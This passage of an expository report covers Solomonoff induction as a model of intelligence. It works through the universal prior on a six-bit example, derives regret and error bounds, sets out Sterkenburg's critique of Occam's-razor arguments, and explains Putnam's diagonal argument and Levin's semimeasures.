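# Solomonoff-style simplicity priors as a model of intelligence

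## What the simplicity prior is and three claims made for it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones, and averages their predictions. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) proposed it in the early 1960s. No computer can carry it out exactly, but some theorists treat it as the standard for all learning. In the last few years, researchers have returned to it to try to explain why neural networks do so well on new problems.

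### Why data alone do not settle a prediction

The method answers the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Any finite set of observations fits many rules, and those rules give different predictions about what comes next. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough that the possible rules can be counted. An unknown rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. Given that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, the task is to predict what it returns for 0.

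Most people will say 0, using the rule that every number maps to itself. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the result replaced by its remainder on division by 19, fits the observations just as well. Its product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so it returns those numbers unchanged, but it sends 0 to 9. In total, 19¹⁶ rules fit, about 288 quintillion, and they are split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0.

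A learner that treats all rules alike therefore learns nothing from the three observations. It gives each answer a one in nineteen chance both before and after seeing them. The No Free Lunch theorems show more generally that, averaged over all conceivable rules, no learning method beats chance on cases outside its data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one continuation to another that fits the data equally well, and any learner that does better than guessing has one.

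Statistical learning theory supports choosing from a small family of rules, because a small family is unlikely to contain a rule that fits the data by luck. This is sound, but it doesn't determine which small family to use. In the example, 361 rules have the form ax + b, but 361 also have the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the strange cubic above.

Experience cannot supply the first bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule. Each day, a creature survives only if its rule gives the right answer for that day's number. If the population starts with every possible rule in equal numbers, those that survive three days do no better than chance on a new number, and only one in nineteen of them survives day four. Evolution can sharpen an existing bias but cannot create one.

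### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff proposed favouring whatever a short computer program can express. In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits that a fixed computer turns into output. The fixed computer has to be a universal machine, one that can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translation. Ignoring its limited memory, an ordinary laptop qualifies because it can run an emulator for any other machine.

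The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a given universal machine. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

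A learner's prior is the set of weights it gives to its hypotheses before it sees the data, and its posterior is the set of weights afterwards. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling the weights so that they again add up to one. Solomonoff's prior, also called the universal prior, bases the weights on program length, with each extra bit halving a program's weight. One reason for the halving is that someone who typed bits by tossing a coin would produce a particular program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

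Suppose, with invented numbers, that "return the number itself" takes 20 bits on some machine and the odd cubic takes 50. Both fit the three observations perfectly, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. If 0 then turned out to map to 9, the short program's weight would drop to zero, while the cubic would still have a positive weight.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the practice of keeping unlikely hypotheses to Epicurus, who held that one should never discard a theory consistent with the observations. William of Ockham advised discarding all but the simplest. Solomonoff's method combines the two principles by keeping every program and weighting each by its simplicity. Such a predictor, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses according to their current weights, is called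 a mixture.

Predictors in this field are usually compared by log loss, measured in bits. The loss on a single prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, one eighth gives three bits, 99 per cent gives about a seventieth of a bit, and zero gives an infinite loss. Losses add up along a sequence, and the regret of one predictor against another is the difference between their totals on the same data. The regret of Solomonoff's mixture against any computable predictor, on any data, is at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of that predictor's program.

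### From a summer meeting in 1956 to deep learning

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he also argued about induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem came down to finding an input from which a given machine would compute a desired output. Solomonoff offered the counterexample of predicting the rest of a sequence from its start. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that printed the start and kept going would give a reasonable continuation, but nobody at the meeting took the idea further.

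In a 1960 technical report, Solomonoff proposed that a sequence whose shortest description has n binary digits should get probability 2⁻ⁿ. He published the full account in two papers four years later. In the first, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) put forward several models of induction and warned that the paper held few rigorous results.

Solomonoff needed complexity only as a step toward a prior. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who was interested in information and in what makes a string random, arrived at the same quantity independently and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin, a third discoverer, published a definition in 1969. Kolmogorov later gave Solomonoff credit, but by then the name "Kolmogorov complexity" was becoming established. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the prior rigorous. In 1970 and 1971, he found the right type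 of machine on which to define it and showed that the resulting mixture covers every computable source of data, and somewhat more.

Jorma Rissanen drew on Solomonoff's work to develop a usable statistical method, minimum description length (MDL), which picks the single hypothesis that minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with its help. Marcus Hutter extended the theory from predicting to acting. His theoretical agent, AIXI, uses the universal prior to forecast the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

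Specialists have never quite agreed on how to use Solomonoff's formula, which cannot be computed. Near the end of his life, Solomonoff still maintained in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Gács and Vitányi admired the work but thought the formula could serve only as an ideal, a statement of principles to guide practical methods.

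Deep learning has revived interest in Solomonoff's theory. Large neural networks can fit almost any data, including with rules as perverse as the cubic above, yet in practice they mostly find rules that keep working on new data. This is hard to explain with classical statistics. A built-in preference for simple functions would help explain it, and Solomonoff's theory is the most general existing account of such a preference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a sceptical review by a philosopher of science, counts six papers from 2024 and 2025 that use the theory for this purpose.

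Language models suggest a more direct link. Their basic training lowers log loss on text from many sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out the argument, which builds on earlier work. When a sufficiently flexible model is trained to minimise log loss on many sequences, each drawn from a randomly chosen source, the best it can do is predict as the mixture of all the sources would, with each source's prior weight equal to its frequency in training. If those frequencies followed the universal prior, the perfect model would be Solomonoff's predictor.

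### Three different claims

Enthusiasm for the theory tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The normative claim is that the universal prior defines ideal prediction, and so is the standard for every learner, whether or not any learner resembles it. In one of the strongest statements of this claim, Rathmanner and Hutter write that, through Solomonoff, one can argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". Mathematical results bear on this claim, as do arguments about how much those results matter. A theorem that bounds the mixture's regret against every rival supports the claim. The claim would be weaker if the bound were too loose to matter for the amounts of data people have, or if two equally legitimate universal machines led to different predictions. How brains or networks actually learn is irrelevant, because the claim is about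 ideal prediction.

The descriptive claim, which is empirical, is that successful learners approximate the universal mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues cautiously accept it alongside the normative claim, on what they call preliminary evidence. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposite view in its title. The obvious experiment is to give a learner data that several rules fit, see which continuation it prefers, and check whether its preference falls off with program length at roughly the rate the universal prior sets.

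That experiment is harder than it sounds, for two reasons. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so experimenters have to use a stand-in, such as the string's size after ordinary compression. Worse, the word "approximate" can become meaningless. Sterkenburg points out that for any working predictor, one can design a universal machine relative to which that predictor approximates Solomonoff's. A test is informative only if the experimenter fixes the measure of simplicity before looking at the learner, and if a more ordinary hypothesis, such as that the learner merely favors smooth curves, would have led to a different result.

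Even a good approximation may lack the strengths of the ideal predictor. Li and Teng calculate how much the two can differ. If a model's total log loss, averaged over all sources, is only a hundredth of a bit worse than the exact mixture's, its extra prediction error is also tiny on average. But on a source with a prior weight of one in a million, the model's squared errors can add up to thousands, while the exact mixture's add up to about 14 at most, however long the sequence runs. Good average scores on common material are therefore weak evidence that a learner has Solomonoff's guarantee, which would have to be checked on rare sources.

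The constitutive claim is the strongest of the three and holds that intelligence just is search over programs. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen put it in nearly those words in a 2024 interview, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. The claim is easily confused with Rathmanner and Hutter's suggestion that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal induction combined with optimal decision making. Their suggestion defines the ideal case and treats prediction as only half of it, whereas Branwen's claim covers actual minds and machines of any ability.

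The claim that intelligence is search over programs requires stronger evidence than the claim that the two are correlated. If it is true, systems that search more should be more capable, systems that do no searching should fail at tasks that call for intelligence, and other ingredients, such as built-in knowledge or well-chosen training examples, should help only by shortening the search. Every computation runs some program, so the claim is empty unless its defenders can describe a possible learner that would not count as searching.

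None of the three claims implies the others. For example, someone could accept the universal prior as the ideal but believe that no brain comes close to it, or find that networks prefer short programs but doubt that this makes their predictions right.

This report tests the claims against nine cases. Five come from theory: the ideal predictor itself, the sequences that defeat any computable predictor, the choice of programming language, Levin's universal search for short programs, and AIXI. The other four involve working systems: networks trained on the output of random programs, ordinary neural networks, language models used as compressors, and programs that attempt the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer the rule behind a few coloured grids.

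## Solomonoff's predictor worked through on six bits

Solomonoff's formula sums over infinitely many programs, so no computer can finish it. A version with three programs and six bits of data takes only a few lines of arithmetic and behaves like the full predictor in most ways that matter. It also illustrates a dispute over whether the method works because it favours short programs or merely because it leaves no program out.

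### Coin flips as programs

Solomonoff's prior for a string x, usually written M(x), is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input comes from coin flips. The machine reads its input one bit at a time and writes output as it goes, without ever erasing anything. Most inputs produce gibberish or nothing at all, but occasionally the flips spell out a useful program.

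Adding up the probabilities 2^(−|p|) of all the programs p that print x, where |p| is a program's length in bits, gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from printing all of x. Without this condition, the sum would count a four-bit program again as both of the five-bit strings that start with it, and again at every longer length.

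The same quantity is also a mixture. The universal machine first reads a code that tells it which special-purpose machine to imitate, and then passes all later coin flips to the imitation. A code of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k). From then on, a special-purpose machine is running on random input, which makes it a random source of data, and it prints something beginning with x with some probability ν(x). Adding up over all the special-purpose machines gives

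M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), with weights wᵢ = 2^(−kᵢ).

Every program in the first sum has a fixed output, whereas the second sum includes random sources, such as dice or loaded coins. Rathmanner and Hutter find the agreement surprising, and explain it by noting that any random source is a mixture of fixed sequences. They treat the two forms as equal up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter later proved that the two definitions give exactly the same family of predictors. Sterkenburg (2016) bases a criticism of the whole approach on this result in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*.

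If x has appeared, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), where x0 means x followed by a 0. The mixture form gives the same answer one bit at a time, by taking a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions and then updating the weights with Bayes' rule when the bit arrives.

### Three hypotheses and the string 010101

Suppose only three programs on some machine print anything. A two-bit program acts as a fair coin by copying all later input to the output. A four-bit program prints 01 over and over. A nine-bit program prints 010101 and then ones forever. These lengths are invented and would differ on another machine. The data so far are 010101.

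| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Probability of 010101 | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/64 | 2/512 |
| Repeat 01 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 32/512 |
| 010101, then ones forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 |

The last column adds up to 35/512, which is M(010101) on this tiny machine. After the six bits, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 32 : 1. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 1/2 under the coin, 1 under "repeat 01", and 0 under the third program. The mixture therefore predicts 0 with probability (1 + 32 + 0)/35 = 33/35, or about 94 per cent.

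The coin-flip form gives the same total. The copying program prints 010101 only if those six bits follow its two-bit code, so it counts as an eight-bit program with probability 2⁻⁸, or 2/512. The other two programs contribute 2⁻⁴ and 2⁻⁹.

Before any data, the fair coin has the largest weight of the three, four times that of "repeat 01". Each bit then halves the coin's weight, while the two fixed programs keep theirs. If the three weights are scaled to total one at the start, the mixture gives the six observed bits probabilities of 60, 67, 75, 84, 90 and 95 per cent. For the seventh bit, it gives the prediction of "repeat 01" a slightly lower probability, the 94 per cent above, because the third program, which matched "repeat 01" on the first six bits, predicts the opposite bit.

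The full predictor behaves the same way. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after a run of n ones, it gives a zero a probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n. A short program can specify "a million ones, then a zero", but a program that switches to a zero after 982,093 ones has to be longer because it must encode that number. The predictor therefore gives a zero slightly more probability after exactly a million ones than after 982,093, though the probability is negligible either way. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution and add that the effect would average out for someone who had lost count of the ones.

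Some programs also stop printing. Suppose the machine had a fourth program, seven bits long, that printed 010101 and stopped. It would add 4/512 to M(010101) but nothing to either continuation, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 would be 33/39 and 2/39, leaving 4/39 unassigned. A probability assignment whose values may add up to less than one in this way is a semimeasure. M has to be a semimeasure because no general procedure can exclude all the programs that eventually stop printing. Some theorists interpret the unassigned part as the probability that the world ends. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, because anyone who wanted to predict the end of the world could encode it in the data like any other event.

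### When the seventh bit is a 1

MDL would select the single hypothesis with the smallest total length, counting the hypothesis plus the encoded data. The totals are 2 + 6 = 8 bits for the coin, 4 + 0 = 4 bits for "repeat 01" and 9 + 0 = 9 bits for the third program. MDL therefore selects "repeat 01" and predicts with certainty that the next bit is 0.

If a 1 arrives, that prediction incurs an infinite log loss. The mixture gave the 1 a probability of 2/35, so it loses log₂(35/2), or about 4.1 bits. The weight of "repeat 01" drops to zero, leaving the coin and the third program with equal weights. The mixture now gives another 1 a probability of 3/4. If that 1 comes, the probability of another 1 rises to 5/6. If a 0 comes instead, only the coin is left, and the mixture predicts one half from then on.

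MDL must choose a single program rather than mixing them. After 0101011, the coin and the third program tie, with totals of 2 + 7 = 9 bits and 9 + 0 = 9 bits. If MDL breaks the tie in favour of the third program, it risks a second infinite loss on the next bit.

This example is unfair to MDL as statisticians practise it, because they rarely use hypotheses that give all the probability to one outcome. A version of "repeat 01" that allowed each bit a 1 per cent chance of being wrong would have needed 6.6 bits to encode the unexpected bit, but it would not have been ruled out. Sterkenburg also points out that MDL measures the complexity of whole families of models, whereas Solomonoff's theory measures that of single hypotheses or strings, and that Rissanen called the older theory's role in his own work purely inspirational.

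Averaging has an advantage even if no single error is ruinous. Suppose there are sixteen hypotheses of four bits each. One prints ones forever, and the others switch to zeros after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15 ones. A learner always adopts one surviving hypothesis, breaking ties in favour of the earliest switch. If the data are all ones, it wrongly predicts a zero fifteen times in a row. The mixture gives the first disputed bit a probability of 15/16, the next 14/15, and so on down to 1/2. These fractions multiply to 1/16, so its total loss is 4 bits. With 1,024 such hypotheses of ten bits each, the learner makes 1,023 mistakes while the mixture loses 10 bits.

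### Bounds on regret and error

The guarantee behind these numbers takes two lines to prove. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

This is dominance, the property that a mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each of its members gives it. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string, so a predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

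−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The left-hand side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the hypothesis's total loss. The mixture's regret against any hypothesis is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ, which is k bits for a weight of 2^(−k).

In the toy example, "repeat 01" predicts all six bits perfectly, so its loss is zero. The mixture's total loss is −log₂(35/512), or 3.87 bits, just under the limit of 4. About 1.7 of those bits come from the part of the prior that lies outside the three programs. The mixture has already lost 2.1 fewer bits than the coin, which lost 6. If the alternation continues forever, M falls towards 32/512, and the regret rises towards 4 bits without passing it.

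The proof holds wherever the data came from. An opponent who knew the method could choose every bit to make it predict badly, and the regret against each hypothesis would still stay within its limit. Sterkenburg thinks this is what makes the theory philosophically interesting. It is hard to see why everything in nature should be computable, but plausible that people can only design prediction methods that a computer can at least approximate. On this reading, the mixture has bounded regret against every method anyone could build, although nobody can run the mixture itself.

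A second guarantee, which Solomonoff proved in 1978, does assume something about the data. Suppose they come from a computable source μ, which may be random, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. At each step, compare the probability that M gives to a 1 with the true probability, and square the difference. The expected total of these squared errors, over an infinite sequence, is at most

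(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ),

up to a constant that depends on the machine. Authors who add the errors for both outcomes, 0 and 1, get twice this figure.

The proof starts from the regret bound, which limits M's total expected regret against the true source to K(μ) bits. The expected regret at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and M's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, times the squared difference in the probability of a 1. Dividing the limit of K(μ) bits by 2/ln 2 gives the bound.

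Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 35, so M's probability can be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 occasions, on average. After the last of these, it stays within 0.1. The bound doesn't determine when those occasions fall. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a shorter derivation for a sequence with no randomness. If M gives the correct bit probability p, the probability it places on the wrong bit, 1 − p, is never more than −ln p, so the total probability M places on wrong bits is at most K(μ) ln 2.

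A total like this can make a predictor look much worse than it is. Rathmanner and Hutter consider an image with a complexity of about a million bits, repeated over and over. The bound allows roughly 700,000 errors, but nearly all of them would come during the first copy, because after that a very short program can predict the rest by copying. A refined bound accounts for this by replacing K(μ) with the complexity of the source given the data so far, plus the complexity of the number of observations. The refined bound stays high if the source is going to do something that the data so far don't indicate, as the nine-bit program does after 010101.

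The assumption of a computable source is also less restrictive than it looks. Consider a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can calculate. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). A very short program can apply this rule, so M's regret against it is bounded by a small constant. M therefore learns the coin's bias about as well as Laplace's rule does.

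### Does simplicity do any of the work?

The regret proof assumes only one thing about a hypothesis's weight, that it is greater than zero, so the proof would hold unchanged even if the weights had nothing to do with program length.

Swapping two weights in the toy example illustrates this. "Repeat 01" now has weight 1/512 and the nine-bit program has weight 1/16. After 010101, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 32, and the mixture assigns probability 33/35 to a 1 as the next bit. If the alternation continues, the swapped mixture loses about 4.1 bits on the seventh bit, then recovers and predicts almost perfectly. Its regret against "repeat 01" can reach 9 bits, compared with 4 for the original. Both regrets are finite, and both mixtures converge to correct predictions.

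Sterkenburg uses this feature of the proof against a popular argument for Occam's razor. According to that argument, favouring simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations and converge on the truth in essentially every case. Sterkenburg accepts both premises but denies that the first explains the second. By the theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the mixtures that give positive weight to every source whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with weights that a program can approximate in the same way. "Essentially every case" therefore means every case in which the data come from one of those sources. The argument then shows only that predictors built on an assumption about the source do well when the assumption holds, which is true of any mixture over any countable set of hypotheses.

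In a later review, Sterkenburg adds that even the link between weight and length is optional. One can define M by feeding universal machines bits from many random sources other than fair coin flips, such as a suitably biased coin, and get the same family of predictors. Two programs of equal length may then have unequal probabilities, so the rule that each extra bit halves the weight no longer holds. On this account, dominance provably makes the predictors reliable, and it is "not clear what Occam's razor adds".

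Part of the preference for short programs is unavoidable, though. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot have equal weights, because any positive number added to itself forever exceeds one. At most a thousand programs can have a weight of a thousandth or more, so every program beyond some length must have a smaller weight. The same is true for a millionth or any other positive weight. Any prior over all programs therefore gives tiny weights to very long ones, but it can still rank the shorter ones in any order, as the perverse mixture does.

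Rathmanner and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity by trying to derive it from a more basic assumption, that all programs of some fixed length have equal weight. A shorter program can be padded to that length with arbitrary bits, and the shorter it is, the more paddings there are. On the toy machine, there are 512 strings of nine bits. The copying program followed by 010101 uses eight bits and leaves one free, so 2 of the strings run it. "Repeat 01" uses four bits and leaves five free, so 32 strings run it. The nine-bit program leaves none free, so only 1 string runs it. These counts give the same weights as before, 2 : 32 : 1. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

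The derivation is correct, but the result depends on what one chooses to be impartial about. In an example from the same treatise, someone is about to draw 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. Treating every possible number of black balls as equally likely gives a flat prior over the urn's contents, whereas treating every possible sequence of draws as equally likely gives a prior sharply peaked at half and half. Impartiality among bit strings is another such choice, and Sterkenburg notes that defining the predictors in another way removes both it and the fair coin. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the universal prior, unlike ordinary impartial priors, barely changes when one redescribes the hypotheses. This robustness doesn't by itself show that short programs are more likely to be right.

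Their treatment of ravens meets a similar objection. Suppose a statistician starts with a flat prior over the proportion of ravens that are black and sees 1,000 black ones in a row. The probability that the next ten are all black is 99 per cent, but for the next million it is only 0.1 per cent, and for all future ravens it is zero, however many black ones the statistician has seen. Solomonoff's prior avoids this zero because "always black" has a program and therefore a positive weight, which evidence can raise towards one. But any prior that gives "always black" a positive weight does the same. Rathmanner and Hutter show that reserving half the prior for a proportion of exactly 100 per cent gives 99 per cent confidence in the generalisation after 100 black ravens. The advantage of Solomonoff's prior here is that it gives some weight to every proportion that a program can calculate.

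A stronger argument for program length is Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that any other reasonable prior gives about the same bounds or weaker ones. Suppose a rival prior is computable and gives some hypothesis a weight of 2^(−k). A program can then identify the hypothesis with about k bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the rival prior. The universal prior's limit on regret therefore exceeds the rival's by at most that fixed number. The rival's limit, however, can be much higher than the universal prior's. A prior that gives the i-th hypothesis on a list the weight 1/(i(i + 1)) has a limit of about 2,000 bits for hypothesis number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, although a short program can output that number.

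This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the universal mixture is itself one of the hypotheses in the broad class it averages over. A rival mixture over the same class gives the universal mixture some positive weight, which puts a fixed limit on the rival's regret against it. The 2,000 bits were only a loose upper limit. Sterkenburg observes that any two such mixtures stay within a constant factor of each other on every string, though the constant can be arbitrarily large.

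Long-run convergence therefore does not depend on a preference for simplicity. When data are short, however, constants matter a great deal, and the choice of weights has large effects. After six bits, the original and perverse mixtures make opposite predictions with equal confidence. The original is right more often only if simple continuations are in fact more common. Rathmanner and Hutter think they are, citing the success of compression methods that look for repeating structure in images of natural scenes, and a study that found simple numbers unusually common on the internet. Such evidence makes a preference for simplicity sensible in a world like this one, although a learner cannot get its first bias from experience.

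Ebtekar, Hutter and colleagues have more recently defended the prior on different grounds. They concede that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, since one can always devise a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior makes most probable. They propose favouring predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them given all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet*, for instance, is long but very accessible to anyone with an internet connection.

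A sharper regret bound also holds. Up to a constant, a rival predictor can beat the mixture by at most the amount of information its code contains about the data, beyond what the learner already had. Consider a predictor that uses an endless list of random numbers. Its full description is infinitely long, so the older bound sets no limit. But the random numbers contain no information about the data, so the new bound is small. Program length still matters because a short program can contain only a little information about the data. The theorem only compares predictors, and if the data have no pattern that any of them can find, the mixture and its rivals will all do badly.

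## Putnam's sequence that defeats every computable predictor

Solomonoff's mixture has bounded regret against every predictor that a computer can run. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's full theory appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computer can run a predictor this good.

Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher with whom Solomonoff had argued about induction in Chicago. Carnap hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a formula for how strongly any given evidence supports any given hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam took the programme's aim to be a universal learning machine. Putnam set two conditions for such a machine. It should eventually learn any pattern that a computer could generate, meaning that its probability for the pattern's next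 item rises above one half and stays there. It should also be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no formula meets both conditions.

One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which the prime-numbered ones are red. Carnap replied that his published systems did not assume any order among the objects. He added that he would consider only laws under which an object's colour depends on a fixed number of objects just before it, and that no physicist would take the prime-number law seriously. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so a reconstruction of those methods had to be able to establish it too. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument applies directly to Solomonoff's version of the problem. Solomonoff had treated induction as continuing a sequence, and he gave every program a positive weight, including programs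 that count primes.

### Always writing the less likely bit

Putnam's proof constructs an infinite sequence of bits from any computable predictor. The first bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Every later bit follows the same rule, using the predictor's probability given the bits so far.

Laplace's rule, the coin-tossing formula from the last section, is easy to defeat. Its successive estimates of the chance of a 1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, so the recipe produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and keeps alternating. The rule's estimates never reflect this pattern. It loses 7.1 bits on the first six digits and about 1,005 on the first thousand, while the program "repeat 01" loses none.

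Adding "repeat 01" as a second hypothesis, the obvious repair, only changes which sequence defeats the predictor. Suppose a mixture gives half the weight to "repeat 01" and half to Laplace's rule. It assigns probability 3/4 to an initial 0, so the recipe's sequence starts with 1, which eliminates "repeat 01". The sequence continues with 0 and then 010101..., and the mixture does no better on it than Laplace's rule did on the previous sequence. For any further repair, the same recipe constructs another sequence that defeats the new predictor.

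Any computable predictor gives each bit of the sequence built against it a probability of at most one half, so its log loss grows by at least one bit per step. A program that runs the predictor and always picks the less likely bit predicts the sequence with certainty and has no loss, so the gap between their losses grows without limit.

This rival program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor. Legg (2006) uses this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* to show that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. The same is true of predictors that guess at random, because a program can simulate such a predictor for long enough to estimate its odds, and then write the bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

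In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) states the result in terms of priors. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some infinite sequence that a computer could generate. Someone who starts with such a prior can't learn that sequence, just as someone who starts with a flat prior can't learn that all ravens are black.

The argument also proves that Solomonoff's prior, M, is incomputable. Suppose M were computable. Then a program could run M and always print the less likely next bit. If that program were 500 bits long, then by dominance M would give everything the program prints a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. But each bit at least halves that probability, so after 501 bits it would be at most 2⁻⁵⁰¹, a contradiction.

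Putnam believed that scientists avoid this problem by keeping a queue of hypotheses, adding new ones as people propose them, and predicting with the first one that fits all the data so far. This method eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. With a formula like Carnap's, nobody would need to propose hypotheses, and Putnam found it incredible that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

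The weak point of Putnam's own method is its supply of hypotheses. No computer can list every computable hypothesis and nothing else, so Putnam had to treat the hypotheses as coming from outside the method, perhaps from creative intuition. The philosophers Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same help. Sterkenburg agrees, and notes that if the true hypothesis were among those people supply, a mixture over them would also converge on it. Putnam's theorem therefore limits every method of prediction, including the one he recommended.

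### Levin's escape

The queue is impossible to produce because of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can solve it for all programs. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that applied the first to its own code, then ran forever if the answer was "stops" and stopped if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

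A program counts as a predictor only if it returns a probability after every possible past. Some programs run forever on some pasts instead, and no general procedure can separate them from the predictors. If one could, a computer could list all the predictors and mix them, and the mixture would be a computable predictor with bounded regret against each of them. Putnam's sequence shows that no such predictor exists.

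Levin's solution was to include all programs, even those that get stuck. Programs are finite strings of bits, so they are easy to list. Each program defines a semimeasure when run on random input. A mixture of all these semimeasures is another semimeasure of the same kind, so the class contains a universal member that dominates all the rest.

An example with programs that take a number and return a number shows why Putnam's trick fails here. If we number these programs, we can define a contrary program that, given n, returns one more than program n returns for n. If the contrary program is number 57 on the list, then for 57 it has to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. But if programs may run forever without returning anything, program 57 does that when given 57, and there is no contradiction.

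The drawback of Levin's change is that no program can calculate M(x). A program can approach it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. With the three programs from the last section, the estimate of M(010101) might rise from 2/512 when the copying program finishes to 34/512 and then 35/512. The estimate can never fall, but on a real universal machine infinitely many programs are always still running, and nobody can tell in general which of them will add to it.

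### Estimates that rise and fall

Solomonoff's predictor divides one such total by another, M(x0)/M(x), and the estimate of this ratio can rise or fall as the computation continues. Suppose the computation finds the copying program first, then "repeat 01", then the nine-bit program that switches to ones, then the seven-bit program that prints 010101 and stops. The estimated probability that the next bit is 0 starts at 50 per cent, rises to 97, then falls to 94 and 85.

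The estimates eventually settle on the right value, but there is never a sign that they have. This makes M's predictions limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare the procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which one can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. They also determine how far several versions of the prior are from being computable.

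| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Give the value to any accuracy requested, then stop | Laplace's rule |
| Approximable from below | Give estimates that only rise towards the value | M(x) |
| Limit-computable | Give estimates that settle on the value but may rise or fall on the way | M's probability for the next bit |
| Beyond limit-computable | No program gives estimates that settle on the value | M without the programs that stop printing, on some universal machines |

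Logicians rank such quantities by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the definition. M(x) is greater than 0.3 if there is a stage at which the estimate exceeds 0.3. M's prediction is greater than 0.3 if there is a stage after which every estimate stays above some fixed number greater than 0.3. Removing the programs that stop printing raises the rank further, because a program belongs in the sum only if, for every length, there is a stage at which its output has reached that length.

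Solomonoff's milder remedy for the missing probability was to rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to one. The rescaled prior keeps its dominance and its predictions remain limit-computable, but a program can no longer approach the prior from below.

### A proof with runs of ones

No program can approach M's predictions from below, though a program can approach M itself this way. Leike and Hutter proved this using sequences in which every bit appears twice. Sterkenburg later gave a shorter proof.

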